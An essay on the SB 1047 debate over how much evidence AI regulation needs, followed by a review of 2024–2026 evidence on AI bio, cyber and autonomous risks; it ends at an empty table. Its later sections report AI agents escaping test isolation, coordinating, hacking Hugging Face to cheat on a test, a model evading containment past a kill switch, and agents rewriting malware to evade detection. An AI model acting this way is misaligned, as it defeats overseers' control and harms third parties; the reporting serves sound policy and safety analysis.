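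Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raised concern about AI. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. Several of them work for advocacy groups that want to know which messages work, and they did not test whether one worry displaces another. But if warnings of extinction do not hold the public's attention well, they are unlikely to draw much of it away from jobs and discrimination.

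## How much evidence a legislature needs before it acts

Lofgren wanted more study before California passed a law, and Wiener wanted to act sooner, but neither said how much evidence would be enough. That depends a good deal on how much the law requires and on whether waiting would produce better evidence.

### The case for waiting

The most careful case against legislating on forecasts of AI catastrophe is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They considered three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past extinctions from AI to count. An astronomer can estimate the odds of a huge asteroid impact by combining physics with records of thousands of small ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgment, and informed people's judgments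 differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and a quarter of the AI experts put it at 12 percent or more. The median "superforecaster", someone trained and practised in forecasting, put it at 0.38 percent. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few had changed their minds.

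A forecaster's good track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One of them never gives a figure below 1 percent, so she would exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. On a standard scoring rule, it would still take about a hundred million forecasts to show that she was the worse forecaster.

They also argued on political grounds that a government owes an explanation to the people it restricts, and that a hunch among experts is a poor one, particularly if the burden falls on one group, such as people who rely on open models.

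This is a strong argument against using probabilities of extinction, but a weaker one against SB 1047. Cyberattacks costing more than $500 million have happened, so estimates can start from past cases, although those cases don't show how much AI will add to the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor still wanted governments to adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They opposed restrictions on AI development because they thought these were likely to increase existential risk. A reader commented that the uncertainty applies to both sides, which seems right. If nobody can estimate the danger, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would make it worse.

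Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophe, but recommends that policymakers use other tools as well as asking experts to estimate its probability.

A second reason to wait is that an early law may adopt the wrong measure. SB 1047 used the computing power and cost of training to determine which models it covered. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Newsom requested when he vetoed the bill, explains how quickly such a measure can go out of date. Developers had begun to get large improvements by using more computing power when a model answers a question, not just when it trains. Better algorithms had also reduced the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. Under SB 1047, only the Legislature could have lowered the $100 million floor to cover a dangerous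 model that cost less to train.

Precautions also have downsides. A company that has to run useless tests has less time for useful ones, and delaying a model may delay a medicine that somebody would have discovered with it.

### The case for acting

A legislature can repeal a bad law, but it cannot undo a mass-casualty attack or recall an open model from everyone who has downloaded it. Legislation is also slow. Even if Newsom had signed the bill, its annual audits would not have started until 2026, more than two years after Wiener published his outline in September 2023. A legislature that waits for clear evidence will face a similar delay after the evidence arrives.

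A clean safety record can be less reassuring than it looks. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which made nine successful flights before it exploded on its tenth in 1986. Nine successes are weak evidence against even a large risk, because a shuttle with a one in ten chance of disaster on every flight would still complete nine in a row 39 percent of the time.

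The argument that bears most directly on SB 1047 is that some evidence won't appear unless the law requires it. In early 2023, users found that Microsoft's new Bing Chat sometimes deceived or threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on their causes, although other developers could have learned from one. Companies also have a legal reason not to write such things down. Casper and colleagues quote lawyers who warn that an engineer's email about a dangerous design may later help the other side in court. When reporting is voluntary, companies therefore tend to produce less evidence of danger than they could, and opponents of regulation can then cite the lack of evidence.

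### Precautionary principles

The precautionary principle is the usual name for acting before the evidence is complete, but people use the term for several different rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* includes two well-known versions. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one excuse for delay but doesn't require anyone to act. The stronger Wingspread statement, which scientists, lawyers and environmentalists wrote in 1998, calls for precautions and places the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a risky activity.

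SB 1047 moved from something like the Wingspread rule towards the Rio rule. The spring version put the burden of proof on the developer, but the final version allowed a developer to release a model without proving it harmless.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) rejected the principle's strong form because it "leads in no directions at all". Regulation and inaction both create risks, so a rule that demands proof of safety would forbid both. For example, a ban on a new AI model might prevent a cyberattack but also deprive defenders of a tool for finding flaws in their own software.

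Three years later, *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) defended the narrower rule that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. Sunstein gave three grounds. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Politicians may put off precautions without good reason, because the costs come immediately and the benefits much later. And risk, where people know the probabilities, differs from uncertainty, where they don't.

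One rule for deciding under uncertainty is maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Following it everywhere would be absurdly timid, because it would mean turning down a gamble that pays either 5 or 15 in favour of one that pays 6 or 7. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that meet four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out: there are no reliable probabilities, the decision-makers care little about what they could gain beyond the safe option, the options they reject have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic.

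Nobody had reliable probabilities for SB 1047's harms. Whether the condition about gains is met depends on the policy, because a ban on large models would give up a great deal, while a rule that companies publish their safety plans would give up very little. A $500 million loss is not unacceptable in Gardiner's sense, since businesses have survived larger ones, but mass deaths might be. Critics who called the bill science fiction were in effect denying the last condition, that the threat was realistic. That condition excludes threats that somebody has merely imagined, but it is easier to meet than some critics assumed, because a threat can be realistic without having happened.

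### An expected-loss calculation

Suppose that ten companies would each spend $4 million a year to comply with a law, or $40 million in total. Without the law, there is some probability *p* each year that an AI model will enable an attack costing $5 billion. The law would prevent one such attack in five. (All of these figures are invented.) The expected benefit of the law each year is

*p* × 0.2 × $5 billion = *p* × $1 billion

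so the law pays for itself if *p* is more than 4 percent. The table shows the expected benefit minus the cost for three values of *p*, and also what happens if the estimate of the cost is wrong by a factor of two.

| Yearly chance of an attack | Expected benefit | Net if the law costs $20 million | Net if it costs $40 million | Net if it costs $80 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 million | −$19 million | −$39 million | −$79 million |
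| 4% | $40 million | +$20 million | 0 | −$40 million |
| 10% | $100 million | +$80 million | +$60 million | +$20 million |

Someone who believes the chance is 0.1 percent should oppose the law at all three costs, and someone who believes it is 10 percent should support it at all three. Compliance costs are the easiest of these numbers to estimate, and arguing about them would not change either person's mind. The answer depends on the probability of an attack, which is the number people know least about. (The share of attacks the law would prevent is nearly as uncertain, and matters just as much.)

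The same figures show why evidence can be worth paying for. A legislator who thinks 0.1 percent and 10 percent equally likely should expect the law to be worth about $10 million a year after costs. If she could find out which figure was right, she would pass the law only if the chance was 10 percent, and could expect a net benefit of $30 million a year (half of $60 million). Finding out is therefore worth nearly $20 million a year. A disclosure rule that cost $5 million and settled the question would be well worth the money. Waiting would cost her the $10 million a year, and she would learn nothing unless somebody else produced the evidence. In theory she could do even better by passing the full law at once and repealing it if the danger turned out to be small, but legislatures are not very good at repealing laws.

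The calculation stops being useful when the loss is human extinction. Eight billion deaths at, say, $10 million each would come to $80 quadrillion. A law that cost $40 million and cut the chance of extinction by a fifth would then be worth passing if the yearly chance was more than one in 400 million. Nobody can show that the chance is lower than that, or that the law wouldn't raise it by as much, for example by driving development to a more careless country, so the same arithmetic can justify opposite policies. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God. For a bill with a $500 million threshold, the numbers at least stay within a range where evidence could change the answer.

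### Newsom's veto message

Newsom (2024) used some of the critics' language in his veto message. He wanted a policy based on "empirical evidence and science", and he contrasted SB 1047 with bills he had signed on "specific, known risks". But he also treated the dangers the bill addressed as real. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", and he disagreed with people who saw "no problem here to solve". His list of "current, rapidly evolving risks" included threats to critical infrastructure, although a month earlier NetChoice and its allies had called attacks on infrastructure, among other harms, entirely theoretical.

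Newsom's main criticism was about which models the bill covered. He argued that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. Casado had made much the same point about a small model trained to design weapons. This argument is a reason to think the bill covered the wrong models or too few, and it makes sense only if some AI models could be dangerous.

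Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. These criteria would work well for software that approves loans or reads X-rays, but they are a poor fit for the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent. Someone at home asking a chatbot about a pathogen is not in a high-risk environment in the ordinary sense, and the conversation involves no sensitive data. The same model may also do basic tasks such as writing poems, but a developer can't isolate its knowledge of microbiology and test only that.

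Newsom asked for an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". A trajectory analysis uses measurements of past models to estimate what future ones will do, so he was asking for a better forecast, not for proof that a model had already caused a disaster. This is a much lower standard than the one in Casado's essay. But Newsom didn't say what the analysis would have to show before he would sign a bill, so he could reject the next bill on the same ground.

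Senator Scott Wiener's office replied that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Those criticisms can both be true, since a law can cover too few models and regulate too many of their uses. Wiener had a stronger argument about the remedy. Newsom wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, pointed out that the bill would mainly have made companies write, publish and follow such protocols. Newsom never explained why that part of the bill needed a trajectory analysis first.

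Casper and colleagues quote the lines on science and fact from Newsom's veto message alongside statements by Lofgren and Casado, as examples of demanding evidence before acting. They leave out his sentence about not waiting for a catastrophe, which makes his position seem closer to Casado's than it was.

### The working group's report

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li and other experts would help the state develop a "science-based trajectory analysis" of the most advanced models, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments, and released the final report on 17 June.

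Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote it, took no position on any particular bill, but they rejected the idea that a legislature should wait until it has seen a harm. In their view, evidence includes historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial testing, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. That is true, but the comparison is generous to their argument, because physicists have a well-tested theory that predicts the effect of a nuclear weapon. Narayanan and Kapoor found no theory of that kind for AI.

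Three longer historical cases carry most of the argument.

The first is the internet, which its designers built for a small community that trusted one another. Researchers were writing about weak computer security by the 1970s, and a 1976 article counted 339 computer crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 the Morris worm infected between 5 and 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. Casado had cited this worm as the kind of real example that should precede new policy. Bommasani and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson, because by the time policymakers had their example, the insecure design was already hard to change. But by their own account, policymakers didn't reform the internet's structure after the worm either, so an early warning might not have moved them.

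In the tobacco case, the companies concealed evidence of harm. By the 1950s good studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the companies' own research confirmed that it was harmful, but in public they emphasised doubt and called for more research. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a mild one-line warning on the packet. In 1998 the companies agreed to a settlement that cost them at least $200 billion over its first 25 years.

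Oil companies behaved similarly. Scientists at ExxonMobil forecast global warming quite accurately, while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. The harm was still a prediction at the time, which makes this the closest of the three cases to AI. Bommasani and colleagues also cite the British government's later estimate that climate change could cost 5 to 20 percent of world output a year, while cutting emissions would cost about 1 percent.

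The tobacco and oil cases are good arguments for making companies disclose what they know, but they are not evidence that AI is dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives. The selection of cases is also one-sided. The report includes shorter, more positive examples from pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts, but no case in which experts feared a technology that turned out to be harmless. Casado's example of GPT-2 would have been a useful addition.

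The group mostly recommended transparency. In a 2024 index, 14 major AI developers scored an average of 31 percent for openness about how they reduced risks and 15 percent for openness about their models' effects after release. Bommasani and colleagues wanted companies to publish more about their safety practices and tests. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers who look for flaws, since many companies' terms of service let them ban these researchers. They favoured a system for reporting harmful incidents, with a narrow definition at first so that officials would not receive more reports than they could handle. They suggested protecting whistleblowers even where nobody has broken the law, because a company that releases a model in violation of its own safety policy may not be doing anything illegal.

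The group partly agreed with Newsom on thresholds. It advised against using training compute alone, but thought it could work as a simple first filter to find models that deserve closer review. The group, whose best-known leader had opposed SB 1047, supported both Newsom's objection to the bill's scope and Wiener's case for acting before a disaster.

### Disclosure, liability and bans

How much evidence a legislature needs depends partly on the kind of rule it is considering. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process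 rule sooner, because the rule will help produce the missing evidence.

"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 measures that would help governments gather evidence about AI risks, including risk assessments, outside audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection. SB 1047 contained versions of many of them. It also placed direct limits on what developers could do, so different sections of the bill needed different amounts of evidence.

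| Rule | What a legislature should know first | Example in SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The danger is plausible, and companies know things about it that the public doesn't | Published safety protocols and incident reports |
| Testing and audits | The tests reveal something useful | Assessment before release and yearly audits |
| Liability | Careful companies can reduce the danger, and courts can recognise care | Reasonable care, with penalties |
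| Ban on release | Somebody can tell which models are too dangerous, and stopping them is worth the lost benefits | No release if an unreasonable risk remained |

The evidence available in 2024 was largely enough to justify requiring disclosure. Lofgren's complaint that the science was immature is a weak objection to a rule that companies must publish their safety plans, and she herself welcomed the bill's new reporting requirements. Her complaint is stronger against the ban on release, because a developer without reliable tests might hold back a safe model or release a dangerous one. Against liability, its strength is somewhere between the two. A court deciding on damages would have a real accident to examine, but Ng's worry about juries judging a company's precautions in hindsight would remain.

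Casper and colleagues slightly underestimate the cost of process rules. They call the downside of requiring large developers to register their models "practically negligible", which is fair for a form but not for a yearly audit. They have a good answer for critics who ask for evidence but object that disclosure is a slippery slope to stricter laws. They reply that this would happen only if legislators found the information persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

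Their historical argument is less convincing. They print three unattributed quotations calling for caution and invite readers to guess the source of each. One comes from a 1965 hearing on tobacco, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from the congressional Democrats' letter against SB 1047. The resemblance is embarrassing but proves little. By 1965 the Surgeon General had already reported that smoking was linked to lung cancer, so the tobacco witness was resisting strong evidence, while Lofgren and her colleagues faced no comparable body of research.

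*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by seventeen academics including Li, Stoica and Narayanan, said that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues also criticised this article. They thought its research milestones were too vague to guide anyone, and complained that five of the academics, including Li and Stoica, had not disclosed their ties to AI businesses.

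Both groups wanted stronger evidence for stronger rules, so they were closer than this suggests, and they soon moved closer still. In July 2025 the same seventeen, joined by Chayes, Cuéllar and another member of the California group, published a fuller version of their case and this time listed outside interests. They acknowledged that industries had used demands for evidence to justify inaction, citing tobacco and oil. They also recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. But they wanted governments only to encourage testing before release, while Casper and colleagues would let governments compel it.

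They also proposed "if-then" rules as a way for people who disagree about the future to agree on a law. The legislature decides in advance what will happen if certain evidence appears. For example, it might require only disclosure now, but add outside testing automatically once a model can reliably guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Someone who thinks this will never happen loses very little by agreeing, and someone who expects it next year won't need a new bill when it does. Choosing the test that triggers the stricter rule is difficult, because companies would have a strong interest in how researchers define and measure it.

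SB 1047 combined its disclosure rules, duty of care and ban on release instead of introducing them in such stages, so a legislator who thought the evidence justified only disclosure still had to vote for or against all three.

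## What has been learned about these harms since 2024

In the summer of 2024, supporters and opponents of SB 1047 argued mostly about models that nobody had built yet. Companies have since built several generations of them, and the evidence now differs by type of harm. For biological weapons, the largest laboratory trial found that AI gave beginners no clear help, but it tested models that are now out of date. For cyberattacks, criminals and spies already use AI to do most of the work in some operations. In July 2026, a group of AI agents broke into another company's systems without being told to.

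A test can show that a model is capable of something dangerous without showing that anyone has tried it or come to harm. Critics in 2024 often asked for evidence of harm, while supporters mostly offered evidence of capability.

### Biological weapons: early trials and precautions

Two studies from January 2024, the month before Wiener introduced the bill, supported the critics. One, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the policy research organisation RAND, reported a trial in which red teams played the part of attackers. According to Walsh (2024), fifteen teams of three each planned one of four kinds of biological attack, all with internet access and some also with one of two unnamed chatbots. The chatbots made no significant difference to the plans (p = 0.64, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two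 times in three). The researchers concluded that language models did not increase the risk of such an attack by a non-state group. Walsh thought this might be an overstatement, because they had tested only planning.

In the other study, by OpenAI, biology experts and students worked on designing a biological threat, some with web search alone and some with GPT-4 as well. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, an article from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, summarized this as "negligible additional risk". That goes too far, because the study may have been too small to detect a larger effect.

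Lofgren's statement in August 2024 that there was little scientific evidence was a fair description of the published trials. The companies' assessments began to change the next year. In 2024, Anthropic had found no significant uplift from Claude 3 in a trial with 30 experts. In 2025, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as well as people without it, according to the comparison of past studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the level at which its policy requires stricter safeguards, so it released the model with those safeguards, according to its *System card* (2025). A month later, OpenAI's head of safety systems said he expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the company's "high" risk class for biology, Fortune (2025) reported.

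These were precautions, and neither company had shown that a model would help someone build a weapon. The spring version of SB 1047 similarly required extra care from a developer that could not rule out a dangerous capability. The Legislature dropped that rule as too demanding, and less than a year later Anthropic applied a similar one to itself.

Anthropic was more definite by September 2026, when it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic had called this second judgment "much less clear" for the earlier Mythos 5 than for previous models, and thought that a version of Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The *Review of the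 CB risk determination* by MCNAIR, an outside group, pointed out how much the September decision depended on evaluations that take a lot of human labour.

A company's judgment that its own model has crossed a threshold is weaker evidence than a trial. It may also help advertise the product as powerful, although the company loses revenue when its safeguards block paying customers.

### A trial in a real laboratory

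By early 2025, o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It was unclear whether a beginner with such a model could do anything dangerous in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience.

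The participants spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, working alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks.

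| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Experts' forecast for the core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |

The difference in the core tasks was not significant (p = 0.759), and neither was the difference in cell culture, though it came close (p = 0.059). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

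This was almost the same as Sriram Krishnan's 2024 test of whether a model could do something that a college student with Google could not. Four-fifths of the participants were undergraduates. The mid-2025 models failed the test on the main measure.

The result is only weakly reassuring because so few people in either group finished. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the share who finished from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only about a third of the time. Hong and colleagues acknowledged this. They also pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that access to models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Mid-2025 models probably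 gave beginners modest help or none, and a very large effect is unlikely.

Even a large effect in the trial would not mean an equally large increase in attacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold improvement in a future version of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

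### Would newer models do better?

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skills that people learn through hands-on practice and cannot get from text. If that is the main obstacle, better chatbots will not help much. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts and found that bad advice also contributed.

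The reanalysis covered one task, in which people had to choose the right pieces of DNA and then join them. Of the 77 people with AI models, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right pieces, but many had asked for several and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore 41 percent (12 of 29), not 21 percent (12 of 56). Choosing the pieces took no manual skill, and the 2025 models often chose wrongly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

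This evidence weakens the claim that laboratory skill is a safe barrier. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) also disputes that claim and argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. But the evidence does not show that a beginner with a 2026 model would succeed, because the 29 people who chose correctly may have been the most able to begin with. Rodriguez, Jia and their colleagues also work for SecureBio, which aims to reduce biological risks, so a new laboratory trial would be better evidence than their forecast.

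The trials of newer models have so far mostly taken place on paper or on a computer:

- In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with several leading models worked for up to 13 hours on computer-based biology problems. They were about four times as accurate as people with only the internet, and beat experts on several of the tests. The models were from 2025, so the contrast with Hong's trial comes from the kind of task.
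- The largest trial, in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 red teams, and 67 specialists judged their work without knowing which teams had used what. The added danger was below the researchers' threshold for concern overall. It was slightly above the threshold for radiological weapons, and biology was the area of least concern.
- In November 2026 the AI developer Reflection compared its Beam model with Kimi K3, a Chinese one, as help for beginners planning to reconstruct a virus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives material help, although the trial was small, one participant's result was far out of line with the rest, and the difference was not significant.

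The large trial is awkward for both sides of the 2024 debate. Supporters and companies talked far more about pathogens than about radioactive material, and the trial suggests that they may have ranked the two risks in the wrong order.

The Beam comparison has a different problem. If a developer measures a new model only against an existing one, two equally dangerous models will each look safe compared with the other. The Assembly committee worried about a similar problem in June 2024.

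None of these trials measures the likelihood of an attack. Turner, who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, reviewed the field with this gap in mind in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026). *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI has also begun to commission, in which the model carries out a simulated laboratory procedure by itself. If machines could do the work, a beginner's lack of laboratory skill would matter much less.

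The evidence of attempts is thin and hard to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases from that year in which researchers had used Claude for work that might have helped someone develop a biological weapon. The company banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* treats these as perhaps the most worrying cases in the company's report, but adds that Anthropic did not name the researchers or their institutions. Nobody is known to have been harmed in these cases, and outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers wanted a weapon, because much research on dangerous pathogens has a legitimate purpose.

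### Cyberattacks

In 2024, Encode Justice's best example of a dangerous cyber capability was a version of GPT-4 with "rudimentary" skill at hacking websites. Two years later, it is settled that AI can help with serious attacks.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber cases, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. One group, whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage, went after more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security products detected the group's malware, agents rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. The same group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

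Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It also collected login credentials for more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. The attackers reached systems at an airline that held tens of millions of passenger records. At an energy company, they claimed they could control the electric-car chargers in customers' homes.

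Whether this counts as marginal risk depends on which of the two 2024 meanings is used. Casado reserved the term for new classes of attack, and extortion and espionage are old. In the usual sense, the added risk looks substantial. Anthropic wrote that lone individuals were now running campaigns of a size that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This is an informed judgment, but the company had no control group of criminals without AI, and it may miss a great deal because it sees only what happens on its own service.

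Measurements of the models' abilities support the same conclusion. In December 2025, OpenAI said it would plan as though new models could pose a "high" risk and described how it was strengthening them for defensive security work, according to Coulton (2025) in *OpenAI*. Eight months later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the higher "critical" class. One of the company's tests is ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software. By July 2026, OpenAI's models had collectively solved 700 of them, or 78 percent.

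No attack in these accounts is known to have reached the scale of a critical harm. None is reported to have killed anyone, and Anthropic's case studies give numbers of stolen records and victims, not dollar losses. The total cost could still be large. If the theft from the software company cost each of its 200 customers $2.5 million, a hypothetical figure that no one has published, the total would be $500 million. Even then, the theft would have counted under SB 1047's infrastructure category only if the victims were critical infrastructure, which most companies are not. The developers also do not say which of their models cost over $100 million to train.

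For that category, the bill also required that a model conduct the attack or give precise instructions for it. Cases like these would now easily meet that requirement. In 2024, a model conducting a cyberattack was one of the more futuristic scenarios in the bill.

### AI acting on its own

Critics were most scornful about the danger of AI acting without human direction, which Lemley and Midha both played down. In 2024 supporters had no serious incident to point to.

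An example came in July 2026, from OpenAI's tests of how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. The models had weaker safeguards than in OpenAI's products, and the agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around the restrictions, found ways to exchange messages and reached the internet. Agents that were stuck on their tasks then searched other companies' systems for the answers. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, ran their own commands on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research computing. The main cause was a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release.

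Fortune (2026) called this the first significant autonomous AI hack, and its reporter compared the printed account she was carrying to a science-fiction novel. The Peak's magazine article *We read the OpenAI-Hugging Face technical report* likewise says the event "reads like science fiction".

There are good reasons not to overstate the Hugging Face incident. The loss was small, and people had asked these agents to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and OpenAI found no plan to escape for its own sake. Many of them already had the answer they needed and continued because they were mistaken about how OpenAI would grade the test.

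But SB 1047's clause on autonomous crime covered what a model did under limited supervision, whether or not the model had ambitions. These agents used other people's login details to enter a company's servers, and some of their written reasoning described this as probably unauthorised. If a person had behaved the same way, a jury would have had little trouble inferring intent.

The incident was far from a critical harm, because it injured nobody and caused no known loss close to $500 million. If the research model was large enough for the bill to cover, OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident as a "safety incident" within 72 hours. The bill's ban on using dangerous models would not have prevented it, since the ban exempted evaluation. The relevant duties were to secure the model and to be able to shut it down, which applied before and during training.

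A shutdown duty helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. By OpenAI's account, an agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and one of its teams saw signs of such activity that month. The people handling a related security problem in early July did not know how significant those signs were. The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, 54 days after an agent first reached the internet and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

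Most of what the public knows comes from OpenAI, the company that made the mistake. It published a 37-page account and asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI limited the groups to the events of 7 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier warning signs, which fell outside that period.

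### The September pause and the risk assessments

July's breach was the most serious incident of the year but not the only one. That month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described another model, built for long-running tasks, that failed in ways the company's pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused its employees' access to it. In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured the test, according to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu as *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). According to the same report, Anthropic had also disclosed a security incident involving its AI, and members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

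In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. On 20 September another research model got past the company's internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped training and testing its most capable models, and the company did not resume until 1 October. OpenAI's kill switch had failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). In October OpenAI said it would no longer give its most advanced models any internet access during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

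In 2024, the argument about kill switches focused on students who download open models. The failure in September concerned what SB 1047 actually required, which was that a company be able to stop a model on its own computers. Critics had treated this requirement as a burden on developers, but few had asked whether developers could meet it.

The September escape did no reported damage. It matters because it happened two months after the July breach, at a company that had just spent heavily to prevent another.

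Formal assessments of this danger have become slightly more pessimistic. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let outside researchers assess the risks from agents working inside the companies. This pilot exercise led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", though it thought the evidence might still support the lower rating. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, notes that the same report also covers the dangers of chemical and biological weapons and of automating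 AI research.

### Capability, attempt and harm

| | Capability shown in tests | Attempts | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
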